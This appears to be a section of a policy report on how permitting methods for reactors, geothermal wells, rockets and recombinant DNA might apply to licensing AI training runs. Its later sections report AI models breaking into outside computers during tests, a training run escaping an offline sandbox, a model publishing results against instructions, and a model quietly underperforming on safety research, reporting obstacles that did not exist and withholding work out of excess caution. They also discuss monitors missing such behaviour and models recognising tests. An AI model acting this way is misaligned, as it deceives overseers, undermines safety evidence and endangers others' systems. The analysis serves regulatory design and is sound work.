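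### How the air quality standards work

The EPA limits six common pollutants in outdoor air. Since 1977 the law has required it to review the science behind each limit every five years, in four steps:

1. EPA research staff summarise the evidence on how the pollutant affects health.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary.
3. EPA policy officials consider whether the evidence justifies a different limit.
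4. The head of the EPA decides.

The reviews changed how the EPA controls particles in the air. The agency first measured all suspended particles, because the early concern was visible smoke. Studies then linked illness more closely to small particles, so the EPA limited those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews, and the National Academies advised on which gaps in knowledge mattered most.

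These changes had large effects. By one government estimate, about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation came from clean air rules, and one analyst attributed 90% of that share to controlling particles. Together, these figures imply that controlling particles produced about two-thirds of the total measured benefits, although both figures are very uncertain.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. The schedule failed in these cases, but they are still a good argument for setting one in law, because outsiders could enforce the deadline. The six review cycles that the researchers could not confirm were only policy statements, which gave outsiders nothing to enforce.

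The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) still treats the air quality reviews as the closest existing model for rules on uncertain technologies. It notes two limitations that matter for permits: the reviews follow a calendar instead of starting when conditions change, and most agencies lack the EPA's legal authority to run them. Morgan adds that research is often the weakest part of adaptive systems, including this one.

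### Where the permit cases fit

Haute-Sorne comes closest to planned adaptation, because the company had to gather new evidence before the cantonal government would decide on the second phase. But it has not yet decided, so nobody knows whether unfavourable evidence would stop the project.

At Pohang, by contrast, the consortium raised its threshold for stopping work after an earthquake had exceeded the old threshold, even though it had no new evidence that the higher one was safe.

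Recombinant DNA falls between the two. The NIH had expert evidence about the K-12 strain of E. coli when it relaxed the laboratory rules, but its exceptions for large-scale production were closer to changing the rules without learning more about the risks.

Early reactor regulators made the opposite mistake. Four years after Rasmussen's team had pointed to small leaks and human error, the NRC and the industry still assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of an accident like Three Mile Island. Regulators also delayed learning when the AEC moved money to breeder reactor development from the Idaho reactor, which engineers had planned since the early 1960s for testing emergency cooling.

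The grid case is another example of learning without changing, over a shorter period. NERC investigated the 2024 event, but data centres had no mandatory standards when the larger event occurred two years later. FERC's order of July 2026 is much closer to planned adaptation.

The FAA has planned how the risk estimates for Starship will change with each flight, but not how the risk limits will change. The NRC planned less for learning from experience in its new reactor rules. Part 53 came into force before any reactor in the Department of Energy's pilot programme had started up, and Congress and the president were responding mainly to complaints about delay and cost.

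### How often agencies revise their rules

McCray and colleagues looked for planned reviews, so their survey does not measure how often agencies revise rules for other reasons. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) traced 183 rules from the EPA, the workplace safety agency and the communications regulator. The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once and made 462 revisions in all.

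More than 99% of these revisions came from the agencies' ordinary work, not from the formal reviews of old rules that presidents and Congress have repeatedly ordered. Agencies most often acted without any apparent outside prompt, and next most often after interest groups had asked for a change, either informally or by petition. Courts prompted fewer revisions, but some of those were among the most important.

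The two studies are compatible, because regulators can revise rules often without learning much. Many revisions were corrections, and one only changed "of" to "or" in a table. Another changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which apparently turned advice into a legal requirement. Only about a third of the revisions went through the full procedure for public comment. Wagner and colleagues warn that informal revision may favour well-organised groups. A company that wants a looser condition will usually write to the regulator, but neighbours may not know the condition exists.

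Agencies also need to check their formal predictions. In a study of 13 EPA rules cited by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, companies complied differently than expected with nearly 70% of the rules. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agency can misjudge what companies will do even when it understands the hazard.

### When planning to learn is worthwhile

A regulator can also promise to learn even if no useful evidence will arrive. *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, by the legal scholar Doremus, sets out three conditions for using adaptive management with natural resources. The missing information must matter to the decision, it must be obtainable in time, and the manager must still be able to adjust the decision.

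The grid meets all three conditions. Engineers don't know how many data centres will disconnect together, each disturbance provides evidence within minutes, and owners can change their equipment. A reactor's own operating record can't show whether its core will melt less than once in 10,000 years, so it fails the second condition on that question, though tests of the reactor's parts may still help. A geothermal project may fail the third, because nobody can reverse an earthquake and the regulator can use what it learns only to decide on later injections or other sites.

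Doremus found few documented successes and warned that agencies can use a promise of later adjustment to put off unpopular limits. She was writing about rivers, fisheries and wildlife, but the AEC took a similar risk when it postponed hard questions about Fermi 1. She proposes making managers explain beforehand what they expect to learn and why it would be worth the cost.

### Can the regulator still refuse?

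In these cases, staged permission depends on the regulator being able to refuse a later stage. The law has to allow refusal, which was once in doubt for reactors. Congressional reports on the 1954 Act stated that the AEC had to license a plant if the company built it as permitted, but the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the statement as inadvertent.

Refusal also has to be politically and financially possible. Goldberg praises drug and aircraft regulators for setting many small hurdles, so that companies risk less money at each one and can "fail fast". He wanted to help developers, but small hurdles also help regulators, who are more likely to refuse a company that has spent a tenth of its budget than one that has spent all of it.

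A finished plant can still be stopped, as happened with the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. It received its construction permit in 1973 and later a licence for low-power operation. New York's government argued that people could not evacuate Long Island after a major accident, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant's owner eventually agreed not to run it in return for concessions from the state.

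But it was the state, not the NRC, that stopped Shoreham, and the state had no responsibility for getting reactors licensed. When Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire, the NRC adopted a rule that let it assess the owner's emergency plan without the state's cooperation. It then licensed the plant, which had cost more than $6 billion. Late refusal may therefore be more credible when a second authority has its own power to object.

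Stages can also be useful when refusal is unlikely. After Starship's first flight, the FAA made SpaceX complete the safety-related corrections before flying again, although few people expected the agency to end the programme. The pattern is therefore overstated if "refuse" means ending a project for good. A regulator needs to be able to withhold something the company wants. A delay may be enough to get a fault fixed, but if the fault has no practical remedy, the regulator has to refuse.

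### Who the experts work for

Outside experts also seem to help most when they are independent of the applicant. The Swiss Seismological Service could publicly report earthquakes at Haute-Sorne whether or not the company liked it. In 1970 the AEC announced a plan to bury nuclear waste in an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without having thoroughly studied the geology. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 their concerns had proved well founded.

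Independence from the regulator matters too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed the AEC to study whether a melted core could break through the containment of a large reactor. In 1967 the resulting task force concluded that it could if emergency cooling failed. A regulator with many permits to issue has less reason to look for such problems, which is why Congress separated accident investigators from the FAA. After a Starship accident, however, the operator leads the investigation.

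However, applicants are often the best source of measurements. The company's instruments in the Haute-Sorne well recorded far more tiny earthquakes than the public network did, and SpaceX knows far more about its engines than any outsider could. Independent experts are most valuable for checking applicants' measurements and interpreting them.

Independent advice also achieves little if the regulator can ignore it, as the AEC did when it approved Fermi 1 despite the committee's doubts. And there may be too few experts to staff a separate regulator. After the Fermi 1 dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

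### When the hazard changes with scale

A clean safety record at small scale proves little about a larger facility if the hazard changes with size. In the 1960s, American reactor manufacturers practised what Walker and Wellock call "design by extrapolation". They had experience with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts of electricity, but sold designs for 800 and then 1,000 megawatts. Before the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units.

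A reactor with five times the output produces about five times as much heat just after shutdown. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion, so a building that would probably hold after a meltdown in a small reactor might not hold after one in a large reactor. Regulators could not have learned this from the good record of small reactors. A similar problem arose when many data centres switched to their batteries at once.

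Recombinant DNA is the best counterexample. Companies went from 10-litre cultures to factories without demonstrated harm, probably because the bacteria were harmless in any quantity. Small-scale experience is therefore useful when regulators know why the hazard is low and have good reason to think the cause will not change.

Small tests can also make a large facility look more dangerous than it is. In the emergency cooling tests that went badly in 1970 and 1971, the model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Later tests on a working reactor went much better. At Three Mile Island, a large reactor, about half the core melted but the containment held. The reactor had 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in it, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. The accident showed that containment failure was not inevitable in a large reactor, though one case cannot show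 that containment would always hold.

### What a few chosen cases cannot prove

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong or people argued about them. Uneventful permits attract fewer inquiries and histories, so the cases probably overrepresent accidents and disputes. They also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of their outcomes. Haute-Sorne had independent experts, a small injection and strict thresholds, but nobody can tell which of these mattered most, or whether any of them was needed to keep seismic activity low.

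Studying only approved facilities creates another bias. In the early 1960s, public protests helped stop a reactor planned for the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California. Neither ran, so nobody can know whether either would have had an accident.

Suppose two authorities each receive 100 applications, and 10 of the plants in each group would have a serious accident. Both authorities refuse eight of the dangerous plants, so each ends up with two accidents, but one also refuses 30 safe plants. A historian could count the refusals but could not tell which of the refused plants were safe, and so would not know how much harm excessive caution had done.

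The surveys have limits too. McCray and colleagues found many of their 32 initiatives by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, and thought further research might reveal more examples of planned adaptation. Five out of 32 is therefore not an estimate of how common such adaptation is. Wagner and colleagues studied every revision within a few programmes, not a random sample of all federal rules. Both studies mainly covered general rules, which an agency may find easier to change than one company's permit.

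A few cases can disprove a general claim much more easily than they can establish one. Shoreham alone disproves the claim that a finished reactor will always run, but it would take many more cases, including some in which the regulator refused a permit, to estimate how often regulators stop the plants they should stop.

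## Which permitting methods would work for large compute facilities

The main difference between a large compute facility and a reactor or a well is that a trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies it can run it wherever there are suitable chips. A reactor's fuel, by contrast, stays in the building unless something goes badly wrong. A permit for the compute facility therefore does not restrict how copies of the model are used elsewhere.

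A model made up of 2 trillion numbers at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it in about 27 minutes. The original would still be in place, so the site would look the same afterwards. Bacteria can also multiply after they escape, but biologists could use a strain that survives poorly outside the laboratory, whereas a copied model works as well as the original.

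Several risks remain tied to the site. The facility runs generators, uses cooling water and draws power from the grid, and it houses the thousands of chips needed to train the next model. A thief could also steal the model's weights from the building, and a model running there can break into other people's computers before its release, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during tests.

One reason the British government gave for rejecting emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems was that the country could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). This is a good argument against relying on such powers to control a finished model, which could be copied elsewhere, but it does not justify rejecting the powers altogether, since shutting down a British site would stop an attack coming from it.

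### Staged permission

Staged permission works when each stage gives evidence about the next and the regulator can still refuse to permit that next stage. Developers can divide a training run into stages more easily than Geo-Energie Suisse could divide its injections, because they can save a partly trained model, test it and resume later.

Some AI developers have already paused training for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company was also delaying its largest planned run until it had tested smaller ones. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks.

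A refusal would also cause a smaller loss than it does for a reactor, because a company that cannot finish one training run can use the chips for something else. If the authority set a hold point each time the total computing used in a run tripled, the company would have used only a third of the planned computing at the last one before the run finished.

It is less clear that a small training run predicts a large one. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a fault in its GPT-6 Astra model that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not have. The fault was almost absent early in reinforcement learning and grew as training went on. An authority would have to repeat its tests at every hold point, because a good result at one would be little evidence against faults appearing later.

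In both pauses, the company decided when to stop and restart. The US government has also held up models, but without a settled procedure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government's testers had little influence on these decisions. A developer can't prepare for a hold point without knowing what evidence would end it.

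### Failure rates from a reference class

The FAA could estimate how often a new rocket would fail because it had data from dozens of comparable flights, and people mostly agree on what counts as a rocket failure. Small faults in AI are common enough to count. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

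Even a perfect score on 54,000 tasks would rule out only failure rates above about one in 18,000, so a model that did a million tasks a day could still fail about 55 times a day.

Each new model may also behave very differently from the last. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put three OpenAI models in simulated networks to see whether they would attack targets outside their assignment. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, though it had fewer trials. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. A regulator who had predicted Astra's behaviour from the two older models would have greatly underestimated how often it completed these attacks.

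The safety record is too short to be much use in judging the risk of the worst accidents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. If five companies each did two a year, three years without a catastrophe would mean 30 safe runs, which would rule out only catastrophe rates above about one in ten runs.

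### Stop thresholds

A stop threshold needs a measurement that rises before harm occurs and a way to stop in time. In April 2025, OpenAI set two capability levels for itself in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

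In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it had judged the model Critical for cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's framework did not forbid the release. Under the framework, crossing the threshold leads to more precautions, and the company's leaders decide whether those are enough. At the Haute-Sorne geothermal project, by contrast, the canton approved the thresholds and public seismologists measured the earthquakes.

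A model should be easier to stop quickly than a geothermal well, because it does nothing more once paused, whereas the rock under Basel kept slipping for months. OpenAI's automatic monitoring alerts staff when a model appears to have broken an important security rule. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

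The system was tested in practice on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet during an exercise that should have been offline. The alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not work and staff had to end the run by hand. The model had only asked a public chatbot for help, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if it had been attacking a hospital.

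A licensing body could improve on this by requiring unannounced drills and setting a maximum time from alert to stop.

### Prototypes

A prototype is useful if later units share its design and it runs under the conditions they will face. An AI model meets the first requirement better than any reactor does, because every copy of the model is identical.

The second is harder to meet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model soon behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company reported seeing no serious breach in the several weeks after that.

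The record covers only several weeks, but the episode is good evidence for a stage of limited, supervised use between laboratory tests and release. It also shows why this stage needs its own permission. A model with internet access could harm people outside the test, whereas an experimental reactor in the Idaho desert was far from anyone it could hurt. In one internal exercise, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

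### Distance and containment

Distance protected people from early reactors because a radioactive cloud thins out as it spreads. Distance does not protect against an attack over a network, so moving a data centre to the desert would expose fewer people to its noise and fumes but would not reduce the risk from the model.

Containment is more promising. Since the July incidents, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and has designed its controls so that a single breach should not open a path to the internet. The September incident came a month after OpenAI announced these measures. Outside attackers are also a problem. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

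Some containment measures, such as a limit on network speed, are simple enough for a building inspector to check. If the link out of the area where the model is stored carried only 10 megabits a second, the 2-terabyte file in the earlier example would take more than 18 days to transfer, which would give staff time to notice. The limit no longer contains the model once a company publishes it for anyone to download, and a company that sells access needs a much faster connection to its customers.

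### Independent measurement

Independent measurement worked at Haute-Sorne because the seismologists had their own instruments, used a standard scale and could publish what they found. Outside testers of AI models have no standard scale, and the lack of one can completely change what they find.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. But on the British institute's test, which also measured whether models stayed within their assignment, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to go outside it.

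Both results could be correct, since the tasks were different. The British testers found that Astra went out of bounds much less often when its instructions forbade anything not listed. A regulator who had seen only the company's figure would have had no reason to ask how the tasks or instructions affected it. Independent testers are therefore most useful when they run different tests from the developer's and keep some of them secret until the model is finished.

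### Compulsory liability cover

Insurance against earthquakes is possible in Jura because surveyors can tell which cracks in a building are new. But nobody can list the computers an AI model might damage, and the victims may not know who was responsible. According to Mondaq, Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when it reviewed past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. A permit could help by requiring developers to record what their models do and notify anyone affected.

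The largest developers could pay for quite serious harm without insurance. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, whereas Shavell's utility had $100 million. The gap between what a company owns and the damage it could cause is therefore smaller than it was for early reactors, at least for losses in the billions. The gap remains for a catastrophe, which would also wipe out much of the company's value.

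Compulsory insurance would make more difference for small developers. But insurers would have to set premiums with almost no record of losses, and the law would have to settle who pays when someone steals a model and uses it. Keeping the original developer liable would give it a strong reason to protect the model file, and without that liability victims would usually have nobody to claim from. Insurance is therefore most practical for break-ins during training, when there is only one possible culprit and the model is still on the developer's premises.

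### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. The operator has to keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system exists. Belfield suggests that developers could be required to submit one before a large training run, and that regulators might eventually have to approve it, as they do for rocket launches.

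A safety case consists of a claim the developer wants the regulator to accept, the measurements offered as evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For a training run, the claim might be that the model will not damage anyone else's computers. The argument could have three steps, all of which were tested by the incident of 20 September.

| Step in the argument | Evidence the regulator could ask for | What happened on 20 September |
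|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Attempts by outside testers to breach the network controls | It reached the internet |
| If it does, monitors will notice | Staged breaches, with the time to each alert | Alert after about 15 minutes |
| Staff or software will then stop the run before it does harm | Unannounced drills | Automatic stop failed; about two and a half hours by hand |

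According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about monitoring held, but the weakest safeguard was the ability to stop the run.

The whole argument depends heavily on that step. If each step fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled breach is 0.01 × 0.02, or about one in 5,000. If the stop fails half the time, the chance rises to about one in 200. The failures may also share a cause, as they can in a reactor, because a model skilled enough at breaking into networks to defeat the first barrier may also defeat the second.

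*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for cases like this. It describes an inability argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to do the harm in question. This was the easiest argument to make about older models. OpenAI has judged its own models Critical for cybersecurity, so it can no longer use this argument there and has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold.

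Developers publish much of the evidence for a safety case, such as test results and lists of safeguards. OpenAI releases long reports of test results with its models, and in May 2026 it published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The British institute publishes some evaluations but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. A regulator also needs the argument that connects the evidence, because that is where it can find and challenge an assumption like "the model is offline" before the run begins.

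### How well tests predict behaviour

Most of these methods depend on testing the model, and test results can be misleading. OpenAI published an unusually clear example in November 2026. Its researchers had noticed in August that the model Astra was making little progress on some safety research. Astra abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

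To check, they gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, and did not tell the user that it was holding back. Sol performed about the same on both versions.

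IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article from a Chinese technology news site, breaks down the six-point gap:

- Leaving out the cases where Astra openly refused reduced it to 5 points.
- Also leaving out those where its written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help reduced it to 4.7.
- It almost vanished, at 0.75 points, only when the researchers removed every case in which the model had expressed any ethical doubt.

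A monitor that looked only for open refusals and stated decisions to withhold help would therefore have missed most of the gap. Ethical doubts in the model's written reasoning were a much better clue, but a brief doubt does not prove that the model held back. OpenAI's monitors failed to flag most of the cases its staff had noticed.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. It thinks the simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that resembled something harmful, such as training another model to evade monitors. This explanation fits the results better, because telling Astra to be careful made the performance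 gap 50% larger. However, OpenAI has not found the exact cause and can't rule out motives that the model did not express.

The reason a model underperforms on a test matters less to a regulator than the score itself. Suppose a licence requires a model to complete less than 12% of a test of dangerous skills. A model that scores 10% because the test looks like safety research would pass, even if it would score 16% on the same work described differently. Developers also use their models to help with safety research, so a model that does this work badly without being noticed could weaken the evidence in its own safety case.

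GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, according to OpenAI's own account, reported by thezvi. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, unlike a reactor pump, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The British institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take an expert about half an hour without writing out any reasoning (Transformer), which leaves monitors with less to read.

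Tests are still useful. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. A bad result is strong evidence against a model because it rarely has an innocent explanation, while a good result is much weaker evidence in the model's favour. A regulator could strengthen that evidence by disguising the same task in several ways and comparing the scores, and by treating the first months of real use as a further test, with the power to withdraw the licence.

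### Who would staff a licensing body

The British institute is the best available template for the technical staff. It has about 100 employees and has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading AI model it has tested. Its annual budget is about £66 million (Mint's *AI oversight*), and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Apart from senior leaders, staff earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. This suggests that a sense of duty can attract good people, though perhaps not enough to staff a much larger body.

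The institute can't order a company to do anything, and it gets no information about how the leading models are trained. It can find a fault in a finished model but would struggle to judge whether the next training run is safe to begin.

The British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, plus a temporary loan. According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably has about 30, compared with nearly 2,500 at the NRC.

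CAISI has political difficulties as well as financial ones. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and the next one resigned within months. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials now report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This would be a poor arrangement for a licensing body, which must be able to refuse a company the president wants to help, even if being closer to the president brought it more money, as some people think it could.

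The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). If a good tester costs $500,000 a year, the current $10 million budget would pay for 20 testers and leave nothing for computers.

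CAISI's access to AI models depends on the developers' consent. It has voluntary agreements with several companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it announced the latest agreements. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the models are capable of. But a company in a dispute with the government could stop providing access. Congress could fix this by making access a condition of a licence. It would be harder to end the government's dependence on developers for knowledge of how their models work. The NRC and the FAA depend on reactor and rocket developers in the same way.

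Outside auditors could supply some of the missing staff. The companies that accepted the White House Accord have each agreed to hire one, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, describes only a handful of such groups, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Nobody has settled who will pay them, how much they will see or who they will report to.

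OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with such groups. Whoever is right, auditors will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, so a licensing law would need to protect those conversations.

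The government has also had doubts about the evaluators. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience" (Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). A body that employed its own testers could check the auditors' work and would be less open to this criticism, but it would be recruiting from the same few hundred people.

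### Is AI too different from industrial plant?

Some of the evidence above supports the view that these comparisons are a mistake. Engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough to list most of the ways it can fail, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. Unlike a reactor, which has one purpose and stays where it is, a model can do thousands of different tasks, may behave differently during a test than in use, and can be sent to another country within an hour. On this view, a permit system would give the public false confidence, as the advisory committee feared in 1962 that precise siting distances would.

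*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that some uses of advanced AI are safety-critical however the technology works, because their failure could kill people or cause significant damage to property. Not all the methods for safety-critical systems depend on physics. A hold point, for example, needs only a measurement and someone with the power to refuse permission to continue. Recombinant DNA is the most useful precedent, because regulators found workable rules for it even though nobody in 1976 could calculate the risk of an organism that could copy itself.

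The reply is convincing for hold points, independent testing and drills, but much weaker for failure rates, which depended on a long record, and for distance, which depended on how radiation spreads.

Belfield instead compares training the largest models to nuclear energy, because both are physical, expensive and concentrated. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government could therefore deny chips to a company that refuses inspection. The argument holds only while the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing in a few places, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. A licensing body would then have to track the developers and their models, because there would be no large building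 to inspect.
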